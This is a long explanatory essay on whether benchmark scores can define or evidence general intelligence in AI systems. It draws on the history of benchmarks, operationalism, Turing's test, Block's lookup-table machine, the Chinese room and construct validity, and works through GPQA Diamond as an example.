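# Whether general intelligence can be defined by performance on benchmark tasks

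## Benchmarks, general intelligence and three claims about how they are related

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games designed to track progress towards general intelligence. ARC Prize, which runs the test, called the result a major milestone in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* but did not claim that the model was generally intelligent. That month, the science journalist George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that some researchers thought machines had been generally intelligent for years, while others thought they still were not.

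General intelligence, in the loose sense shared by people in this debate, is competence across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has this competence, usually judged by comparison with a human. People can accept the same benchmark score and still disagree about what it implies, because they hold different views of how success at tasks relates to intelligence.

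### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) divide a benchmark into four parts: a problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The problem is to identify the digit in each image. Developers train a model on one set of labelled images and test it on a separate evaluation set. The metric is accuracy, the share of evaluation images that the model labels correctly, and the leaderboard ranks models by it. Current methods reach about 99.87%, or about 13 mistakes on the 10,000 evaluation images. A benchmark is saturated when, as here, the top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the best systems.

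The split is meant to rule out memorisation. A program that merely stored the training images with their labels would score perfectly on those images but might fail on every new one. This safeguard is weaker for today's language models because they train on huge crawls of the web. As an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems points out, the evaluator no longer knows what a model saw beforehand, and a worse model may score higher simply because its training data prepared it better for the test.

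A modern model's benchmark score also depends on its harness, a component that the MNIST example does not show. The harness is the software around the model during a test, and it controls what the model can see, remember and use. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model had to choose which notes to carry forward as it played. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and the best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

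In psychology, a construct is a property that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare benchmarks to human intelligence tests, in which people complete sequences and similar puzzles and a psychologist treats the total score as a sign of their general cognitive ability. The construct for ARC-AGI-3 is far more ambitious than the one for MNIST, which is something like skill at reading digits. ARC-AGI-3 therefore needs more evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that its scores reflect the construct.

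### From the summer of 1966 to the common task

Early AI research had goals this large but no agreed way to score progress on them. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) assigned summer workers at MIT to build "a significant part of a visual system". By the end of July, their program was to pick out balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August, it was to handle harder objects, such as cigarette packs with writing on them, and then tools and cups. The final goal was for it to name objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

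Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the project as typical of the unkept promises that researchers made in those years to their main funder, the US defence research agency DARPA. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, a message to a university mailing list, recalls hearing from Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague, that the group was less naive than the usual story suggests and had a specific early project in mind, not object recognition in general. Papert's list of bricks and cylinders supports this, although the list also included naming objects. However, the memo contains no common set of test pictures and no score, so an outsider would have struggled to tell in September how far the group had got.

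Researchers working on handwriting already had a partial remedy. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and tested other teams' methods on them. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but its accuracy on the shared data was 19.6%. Highleyman then offered to mail the cards to anyone who would pay for copying and postage, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete. When Bledsoe tried his method again on the same characters, he trained it on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

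The practice became official policy only after a collapse of trust. John Pierce, a vice president at Bell Labs, had written of speech recognition that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour", and much of the US funding for such work ended in the 1970s. Funding returned in 1986, when Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, offered it on terms that gave no advantage to glamour. Researchers now call these terms the common task framework. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) lists its elements: public training data with correct answers, a group of competitors who try to infer a prediction rule from those data, and a referee who scores the rules they submit. DARPA's referee was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory that did not compete. According to the abstract of a 2011 talk at the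 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the scheme began as a guard against fraud and turned out to be an unusually good way for researchers to communicate. Some researchers complained at first that it was like being back in first grade, but they were soon testing their own systems every hour.

Much of the framework's success came from its narrowness. A speech recognition score had to reflect only how well a program transcribed speech, and a sponsor could check that against the job the program was for. Raji and colleagues trace the problem to a later period, when researchers kept the benchmark format but no longer tied it to a specific job. For example, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of English-language exercises, and no particular practical use determines what a good score on it has to mean. DARPA had adopted benchmarks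 to get away from grand claims about machine intelligence, but within a few decades people were citing benchmarks to support such claims.

### Why researchers added "general"

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which he warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced artificial general intelligence could set off an arms race between powers of roughly equal strength. Gubrud defined the phrase partly by the range of work a system could do. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could take the place of a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need one.

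The people who spread the term did not know of this paper. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on machines with broad abilities at or above human level. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it without great enthusiasm. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but philosophers already used that for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive a name for a system that played chess as well as IBM's Deep Blue. Goertzel also liked that the new term echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

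Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains the term "artificial general intelligence" as a protest by researchers who felt that their colleagues had settled for single tasks and lost sight of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a slight. She thought it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on limited aims, even though many of those aims later helped advance machine intelligence. Both accounts contrast "general" with success at one task. A set of tasks can therefore hardly show that a system is general unless the set is broad or unusual enough to represent the tasks it leaves out.

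Generality is also different from skill. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Generality comes in degrees because, as Goertzel concedes, every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Goertzel (2014) expected that human-level AGI would be fairly easy to recognise when it arrived (a robot that graduates from university would qualify) and that measuring partial progress would be contentious. Nearly the opposite happened in September 2026, when ARC Prize readily called its result progress and the dispute was over whether human-level AGI had arrived.

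### Definition, criterion and evidence

Let S stand for a high score on some set of tasks and G for general intelligence. Someone who infers G from S may be relying on any of three claims, and much of the argument about AGI comes from people switching between them.

One claim is that G is nothing more than S, which makes performance the definition of intelligence. OpenAI's charter takes this approach when it describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On this view, the results settle whether a system has general intelligence, and a system that fails the tasks lacks it by definition.

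A weaker claim is that performance is a criterion for intelligence. Whatever intelligence consists in, S is enough to establish that it is present, but failure does not establish that it is absent. The best-known example is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing considered passing the test sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might do badly at it, so he was not offering a definition.

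The weakest claim is that performance is evidence of general intelligence, which means only that S raises the probability of G: P(G | S) > P(G). If performance defines general intelligence, it is also a criterion for it, and if it is a criterion, it is also evidence (unless G was already certain). Neither implication holds in reverse.

The claims also fail under different conditions. A single system that scored high without general intelligence would refute both the definition and the criterion, while a single generally intelligent system that scored low would refute only the definition. Neither would refute the claim about evidence, which depends on how often each kind of system scores high. By Bayes' theorem, a high score (S) multiplies the odds of general intelligence (G) by P(S | G) / P(S | not G). If 90% of generally intelligent systems would reach a given score and only 5% of other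 systems would, reaching it multiplies the odds by 18. If developers then train narrow systems for the test until 60% of systems without general intelligence reach that score, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.5, even though the test and the meaning of "intelligence" have not changed.

Temperature shows how a measurement can be good evidence of something without defining it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept is synonymous with the operations used to measure it. If the operation is reading a mercury thermometer, then temperature is the height of the mercury in the tube. But mercury freezes at about −39°C, so the thermometer stops working below that point, and on this definition no lower temperature could exist.

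According to NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, *Inventing Temperature*, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury in 1837 with a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a heated junction of two metals. He had checked it against a thermometer that works by the expansion of air. The thermocouple gave −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. The natural explanation is that air, alcohol and the metal junction all respond to one property distinct from any of their readings. An operationalist can answer that each instrument defines its own temperature, but then has to treat the agreement as a coincidence or explain it by something the instruments have in common.

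A thermometer reading is not a criterion of air temperature either, because in direct sun the instrument can read 35°C while the air around it is much cooler. But it is excellent evidence of air temperature to anyone who knows to keep the thermometer in the shade. Scientists could use such evidence before they had a satisfactory definition of temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale eleven years after Pouillet's measurements. Someone who rejects every definition of intelligence by test scores can therefore still learn about intelligence from those scores. However, Pouillet's instruments worked on different principles and agreed, and researchers have to find out whether intelligence tests agree in that way.

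### Success relative to a goal

Raji and colleagues describe a metric as a way of counting successes and failures, which can be identified only once someone has set a goal. On MNIST the goal is to name the digit in each image, so a program that sorted the images perfectly by the neatness of the handwriting would score no better than chance.

The goal can also be the wrong one, or go out of date. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Orr and Kang report that a team reached the target in June 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but that Netflix never put the winning system into service. It was too complex to be worth the engineering effort. Netflix had also begun streaming films by then, and cared more about what kept people watching than about how they would rate films.

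ARC-AGI-3 also has goals that its designers chose in advance, even though its games come without instructions and the player has to work out what counts as winning. ARC Prize describes these goals as closed-ended. A player who ignored them and mapped how each game works might show curiosity and understanding but would score poorly. Anyone who defines intelligence as performance on such tasks also accepts the designers' choice of goals, and has to say whose goals count and why an intelligent agent should adopt them.

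## Defining intelligence by a test, and the machine that only looks up answers

The strongest claim linking test scores to intelligence is that a test can define it, and the best-known form of this claim dates from a public quarrel over army tests. After the First World War, US army psychologists reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about 14, which caused some alarm. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that a numerical score makes an intelligence test look like a foot rule or a pair of scales. He pointed out that people have learned to isolate length and weight in any object.

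In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a narrow starting point that psychologists would extend as they observed more, and he wished they had picked a more technical word than "intelligence". He noted that some army surgeons had scored low but were still competent surgeons.

### The argument for a definition by test

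Four years later, Bridgman's operationalism applied a similar thought to every scientific concept. Boring came to support the doctrine and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to have coined the name "operationism" for it. Together the two views yield an argument that is stricter than anything Boring said in 1923:

1. A scientific concept means nothing more than the operations that measure it.
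2. The operation that measures intelligence is giving an intelligence test and scoring the answers.
3. Therefore, having a certain degree of intelligence is the same thing as being able to get a certain score on the test.
4. A benchmark can serve as the intelligence test for machines.
5. Therefore, a machine that scores high enough on the benchmark is intelligent by definition.

Defining intelligence by a test would let anyone settle a dispute about AGI by looking at a leaderboard, but it would also mean that every test defines its own kind of intelligence. If a concept is nothing more than a way of measuring, two ways of measuring give two concepts. Bridgman accepted this. He thought that, strictly speaking, the distance to a goalpost 100 metres away and the distance to a star 100,000 light years away should have different names, because they are measured by different operations. The philosopher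 Carl Hempel objected that this would leave science with endless concepts and no unified account of anything.

AI researchers already have tests that rank models differently. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle-based predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher puzzle scores did not reliably rank higher on LMArena. On the strict view, there is nothing to investigate here, because each test defines its own kind of intelligence and it makes no sense to ask which comes closer to measuring intelligence itself.

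Bridgman's own laboratory work fits the doctrine badly. He produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and because the existing gauges broke down, he had to keep devising new ones. If each gauge defined its own quantity, he took the first readings of several new quantities rather than breaking records for pressure. He did allow scientists to keep a single name where two methods gave the same numbers over a shared range, but only as a practical convenience. By 1938 he had admitted that his slogan about meaning was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". A series of ever harder benchmarks raises the same difficulty as Bridgman's gauges, since a score on the newest one counts as progress over the last only if the two measure something in common.

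Defining intelligence by a test conflicts with the ordinary practice of calling some intelligence tests bad. If a printing error put wrong answers in the scoring key, candidates who reasoned correctly would lose marks. Most people would say that the test had failed to measure intelligence, but someone who holds that the test defines intelligence has to say that the misprint changed which candidates were intelligent. The philosopher Donald Gillies made the general point that if a method of measurement defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, so nobody can sensibly ask whether it works.

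Boring wrote that psychologists could not count a maze as an intelligence test for animals until they had shown that performance in it correlated with the ability they wanted to measure, and that no test of pure intelligence existed. Both remarks presuppose a standard beyond any single test. Without one, almost anything can serve as a definition of intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, cite a report that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generate more than $100 billion in profit. A company could meet that definition by raising prices, though lawyers may find such a clause useful because accountants can check it.

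The definition also fails to explain anything. Suppose a student does well on number puzzles and then learns an unfamiliar card game unusually fast. Her friends say that she is bright, and they take this to explain both. If "bright" only means that she does well on number puzzles, they have not explained why she is also good at cards. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle accepted this sort of result. He held that a glass's brittleness is merely the fact that it breaks easily, not the cause of its breaking. But a glassmaker who wants to know which other blows the glass will survive needs to know something about the glass itself. Users of AI are in the same position, because they want models for tasks beyond the benchmark questions.

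Psychologists who still called themselves operationists had largely given up the strict view by the 1950s. They treated an operational definition as a provisional choice of signs to rely on, so a test score counted as evidence of intelligence, and they could still ask whether it was good evidence.

### Turing's replacement for the question

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, declined to define thinking. He argued that if the meaning of "think" lay in how people commonly use the word, a Gallup poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong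 as often as when the game was played with a man and a woman.

Elsewhere Turing described a simpler contest, now called the Turing test, in which the machine tries to pass for a human. He predicted that in about 50 years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He believed the original question, whether machines can think, to be "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

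That remark makes the replacement harder to justify. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, points out that someone could also propose replacing "Can machines think?" with a test of calculating square roots. Most people would reject that test but take Turing's conversation test seriously, and they can only do so by comparing each test with the question it is supposed to replace. Turing partly conceded this when he wrote that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", and he went on to answer nine objections to the idea that machines can think.

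Turing offered the imitation game only as a criterion for thinking. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, notes that Turing said outright in 1952 that he was not trying to define thinking. Many later writers credited him with a definition anyway, and that definition drew the most famous counterexample.

### A machine with every reply in store

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block strengthened the behavioural definition of intelligence before trying to refute it. By "intelligence" he meant the possession of thought or reason, not how much of it someone has. Because a system may pass a test by luck or fail it for an irrelevant reason, he revised the definition to cover what the system would do in general. He also removed the human judge, because he did not want the nature of intelligence to depend on how easily people are fooled.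 Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines of code, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions about them, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block instead required only that the replies be "sensible", and granted for the sake of argument that someone could say what this means without mentioning intelligence.

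Block's last change to the definition dealt with people who could respond sensibly but do not, because they are paralysed or playing dumb. Since these people still have the capacity to respond, he defined intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

Block then described a machine that fits the definition. People can type only so many characters in an hour, so the number of possible conversations lasting at most an hour is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers goes through all of them and records on tape those in which one side's remarks are sensible throughout. The programmers might choose the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When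 the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up.

The machine has a sensible reply stored for whatever the interrogator types. It therefore has the capacity the definition requires, but Block thought it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. So a system can have the whole capacity for sensible conversation without being intelligent, and the definition is false. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a position he called psychologism.

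The argument rests on the judgement that the machine is unintelligent, which Block supported with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so in effect they play each other. Anyone who learns this stops treating the games as a sign of Jones's talent, without changing what they mean by "talent". Block's point doesn't depend on where the replies came from, however. He held that the machine would be just as stupid if its tapes had arisen by cosmic accident, with no clever programmers behind them, because its processing would be just as elementary.

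Philosophers often call the machine "Blockhead", but Copeland traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They wrote in 1956 that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's supposed definition.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the view that a lookup table is not intelligent. He imagines that cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind, and most people accept the program as intelligent. An engineer could in principle transform it automatically into a faster version with all its answers worked out beforehand, which would be a lookup table. McDermott argues that people should then grant the table whatever mental states they granted the program. He suggests that they resist because they look at the trivial search routine and ignore the table.

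This shows that we have only an intuition, and no proof, that the table is stupid. The intuition still seems sound to the extent that each answer was worked out before the conversation began, as with Jones's borrowed moves. Even if McDermott is right, this does little to support the definition, because the earlier objections about rival tests, bad tests and missing explanations do not depend on Block's machine.

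### The size of the table

The table could not exist. Suppose that the keyboard has 100 characters and that a whole conversation runs to 1,000 characters, or around 170 words. Each position can hold any of the 100 characters, so the number of possible conversations is

100¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10²)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table that used a single atom for each conversation would need 10¹⁹²⁰ such universes.

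The table can be made smaller, because the machine needs only one reply at each point and the table has to branch only where the interrogator types. If the interrogator types half of the characters, the number of entries falls to 100⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If the interrogator also sticks to plausible English, with an average of two choices for each character, it falls to 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. That is still about 10⁷⁰ times the number of atoms, and the definition rules out this last reduction anyway because it also requires sensible replies to gibberish. A full table with one entry for every atom would run out after the interrogator had typed 40 characters, since 100⁴⁰ = 10⁸⁰.

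Published estimates of the lookup table's size are also discouraging. Block assumed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. McDermott allowed the interrogator up to 500 characters a turn, drawn mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and found about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. Over 50 exchanges, the table would need more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

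Block thought that programmers might shrink the table with tricks, such as giving the machine a small vocabulary or letting it ramble and lose track of the conversation as a bored person would. McDermott replies that a program with enough such tricks is no longer trivial. If the interrogator says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks for the name, a pure table needs a separate set of entries for every name the interrogator might have given. A programmer can remove nearly all of those entries by storing the name in memory and adding a rule for using it, but then the machine is keeping track of something it was told. If programmers kept making such changes until the machine fitted into a building, nobody could assume in advance that it was as stupid as the table.

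### What a limit on size changes

A machine that cannot store every answer has to exploit regularities instead, and arithmetic is a small example. One of Turing's specimen questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to five digits has 10¹⁰ entries, and a table for numbers with up to ten digits has 10²⁰. The method that children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. It compresses the table by exploiting a regularity in addition. To converse for an hour, a machine of feasible size would have to exploit many regularities in language and in the things people talk about.

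This suggests an amendment, which Block discussed and credited to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without explosive growth in the resources required. Under Shieber's version, storage cannot grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber agrees that Block's machine is logically possible and argues only that an actual test can rule it out for practical purposes.

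Part of Shieber's case is statistical. Passing one conversation does not prove a general capacity, since a monkey at a typewriter might do it once. But Shieber calculates that if a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of succeeding in more than three-quarters of a random sample of *k* conversations would be less than e^(−*k*/16). That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Sampling cannot expose the lookup machine, because it really does have the capacity, so the limit on storage has to rule it out.

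Block's most important answer was that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every case that anyone can coherently describe, including cases that physics forbids. A definition of life that counted paper clips as alive would be wrong, however hard paper clips were to make. He also argued that a limit on resources is a condition on how the machine produces its replies, so anyone who adds one has already accepted psychologism. The limit is hard to state, too. If it forbids explosive growth in resources altogether, human beings may fail it, since human thought may only postpone that growth for as long as people need. If postponing it is enough, some variant of the lookup machine might qualify.

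Against a definition, these answers succeed. The concession to psychologism is a small one, though. An examiner can enforce a limit on size by weighing the machine, with no theory of how it works inside. (Whether such limits belong in a definition of intelligence is a separate matter, which later proposals take up.)

Block's machine is a much weaker objection to the other claims about performance. Copeland argues that Turing needed to claim only that anything that plays the game well in the actual world thinks, and a machine in an imaginary universe with unlimited storage is no counterexample to that. Turing seems to have recognised the importance of practical limits. When the mathematician Max Newman said in a 1952 radio discussion that a computer could analyse chess completely if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years, Turing replied that the time factor would involve "all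 the real technical difficulty".

A high score is stronger evidence of general intelligence the less often systems without general intelligence reach it, that is, the lower P(S | not G) is. Block's machine does not raise this probability, because no one will ever test such a machine. Systems that are easier to build but also lack general intelligence might raise it. Wang (2022) concludes in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that every test contributes some evidence about intelligence but none can settle the matter alone.

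The table is impossible to build only because the interrogator may type anything. MNIST's test set has 10,000 images, so a table with 10,000 entries would score 100% on it and fit on a phone. When a benchmark has a fixed list of questions, a real system could score well by memorising the answers, much like the machine in Block's thought experiment.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a thought experiment that readers often confuse with Block's. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the characters by shape and passes out other characters, which Chinese speakers take for fluent answers, though he understands none of it. Since the man does exactly what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program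 is never enough for understanding.

The systems reply holds that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes, and that the man is only one component, like a processor in a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then hold two systems, one of which understands Chinese while the other has no access to that understanding. Neither side has found a way to settle the dispute that the other accepts, partly because each relies on an intuition about what could have understanding.

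Searle's argument is much broader than Block's. Block argued that one particular process, looking up a stored reply, is too simple to count as thinking. He held that some systems that work purely by manipulating symbols are intelligent, and he rejected Searle's general conclusion. Searle's rulebook can be as sophisticated as anyone likes, and may contain rules for reasoning, learning and planning, so the amendment about size does not answer his argument.

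Searle's conclusion is also about understanding, which he thought requires that symbols mean something to the system that uses them. Broad competence does not obviously require that, so someone could accept his whole argument and still use the room as a translator. The Chinese room therefore bears on whether a high score shows that a machine understands, and only indirectly on whether the machine can handle the next task.

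### Process against performance in recent work

Current disputes about AGI show the same division. Subasioglu and Subasioglu describe an article in *Nature* in which Chen and colleagues argue that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence, judged by increasingly demanding tiers of performance. Chen and colleagues concede that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose, but they hold that performance should decide the question regardless.

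Subasioglu and Subasioglu draw the opposite lesson from that concession, because researchers who cannot explain where their systems' abilities come from have no principled way to decide what to build next. They distinguish human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which is thinking the way people do, and aim for the second. In their terms, a system merely mimics an ability if it produces the outward signs without the mechanism that the ability ordinarily requires. They list five architectural features that "true intelligence" should have, including a way to combine information from several senses and a body of knowledge that the system can revise without retraining.

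Block's argument gives Subasioglu and Subasioglu's five-feature definition less support than it may seem to. He asked readers to imagine Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. He wrote that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His machine shows that one kind of process is not enough for intelligence, but not that any particular process is necessary, so a list of five required features needs a separate argument. Subasioglu and Subasioglu offer their definition as a stipulation and leave open whether a system with all five features would be truly intelligent.

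Dhar and colleagues propose dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring generality, meaning how well and how reliably a model performs across a wide range of tasks. Evaluators would stop treating intelligence as a hidden property behind the scores. This resembles Turing's replacement, and it avoids Block's objection, because someone who never claims that high scorers are intelligent does not have to explain how a lookup machine could score high without being intelligent.

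Their argument against the hidden property is weaker. They imagine engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for breadth and gets a robot with a flexible internal representation that serves all three sports. Another assumes that a single "athletic intelligence" explains success in all of them and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands. But the first robot faces the same demands, and its shared representation looks very much like the hidden property the second engineer was hoping to find.

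Even someone who cares only about performance also has a practical reason to ask how a program gets its answers. Two programs might answer every question on a test of five-digit addition correctly, one by carrying and the other by looking up each sum in a table. Their scores would be identical, but an examiner who looks inside can predict that the first will also add six-digit numbers correctly and that the second will have no entry for them.

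## What a benchmark score is evidence of

Anyone who takes a benchmark score as evidence of something broader has the same problem as the examiner with the two addition programs. Psychologists were working on this problem long before language models existed.

### Validity in psychology

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. An employer can check a typing test by watching people type, but nobody can observe a personality trait directly, so the evidence that a test measures one has to be indirect. Cronbach and Meehl proposed starting from a theory of the trait, working out what else it predicts about people with high scores, and checking whether those predictions hold. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for example, high scorers might sleep worse before an exam. Pouillet's thermocouple gained credibility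 in a similar way, by agreeing with instruments that worked on other principles.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane later shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. For Kane, validity is a property of an interpretation of the scores, so asking whether a test is valid makes little sense until someone has said what they want to conclude from it. The same score on a written driving test may be good evidence that someone knows the traffic rules and poor evidence that they can park.

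Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that validity belongs to the test itself, and that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The lookup table for MNIST shows why causes matter, since skill at reading digits would play no part in its score. On this view, a test of general intelligence in machines could be valid only if machines have some such property, and researchers still disagree about whether they do.

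Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane because they want to know what researchers may conclude from benchmarks. With this approach, people can use a benchmark for a modest purpose without first settling what intelligence is. But anyone who concludes that a system is intelligent still has to answer Borsboom's question, because they also need evidence for a claim about what caused the score.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the inference as

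M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions and I is the conclusion. The measurement and the assumptions together have to imply the conclusion. Anyone can achieve that by assuming enough, so the real work is in supporting the assumptions. Doubts about them also add up. If a conclusion needs three independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%.

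Their procedure, which they trace to Messick, has four steps:

1. State the intended conclusion precisely.
2. List the assumptions that would make it follow from the scores.
3. Gather evidence for and against each assumption.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

### From GPQA Diamond to "PhD-level science"

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 four-choice questions that specialists wrote about biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on average. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

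OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out in 2023, and guessing would give 25%. By September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard with 95.45%, or about 189 of the 198 questions, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. This score isn't directly comparable with the experts' 65%, which covers all 448 questions, because the Diamond selection favours questions that experts can answer.

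People often describe these questions as PhD-level science and infer that a model with a high score can do PhD-level science. Several narrower claims lie between the score and that conclusion, and each step to a broader claim requires another assumption.

The narrowest claim is that the model would also get about 95% of new questions right if the same specialists wrote and checked them in the same way. This requires enough questions, a fair sample of them and a model that has not already seen them. The benchmark's 198 questions are enough for this claim. The standard error of a 95% score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably within three points of the score. That margin is too wide to rank the ten best models, since only 2.3 points separate the first from the tenth. The assumption that the model has not seen the questions is weak, because they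 have been public for years.

A wider claim is that the model can answer graduate-level science questions. The score would support this claim only if the 198 questions represented all such questions. They don't, because they cover only three sciences and every question gives four options, one of them correct. A student who can rule out three options gets the mark without having to produce the answer, which examiners in many graduate courses would require.

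A still broader claim is that the model has a scientist's command of the subject. This is a reasonable inference about a person who does well on these questions, because people usually acquire such knowledge through scientific training that also teaches them much else. Extending the inference to a model assumes that the same abilities occur together in models. Models learn very differently from people, so that assumption needs to be tested.

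To conclude that the model can do PhD-level science, one must also assume that the work consists largely of answering questions like these. That is far from true, because in GPQA somebody else has chosen the problem, supplied the information needed to solve it and ensured that one of four answers is right, whereas a doctoral student has to do most of this alone.

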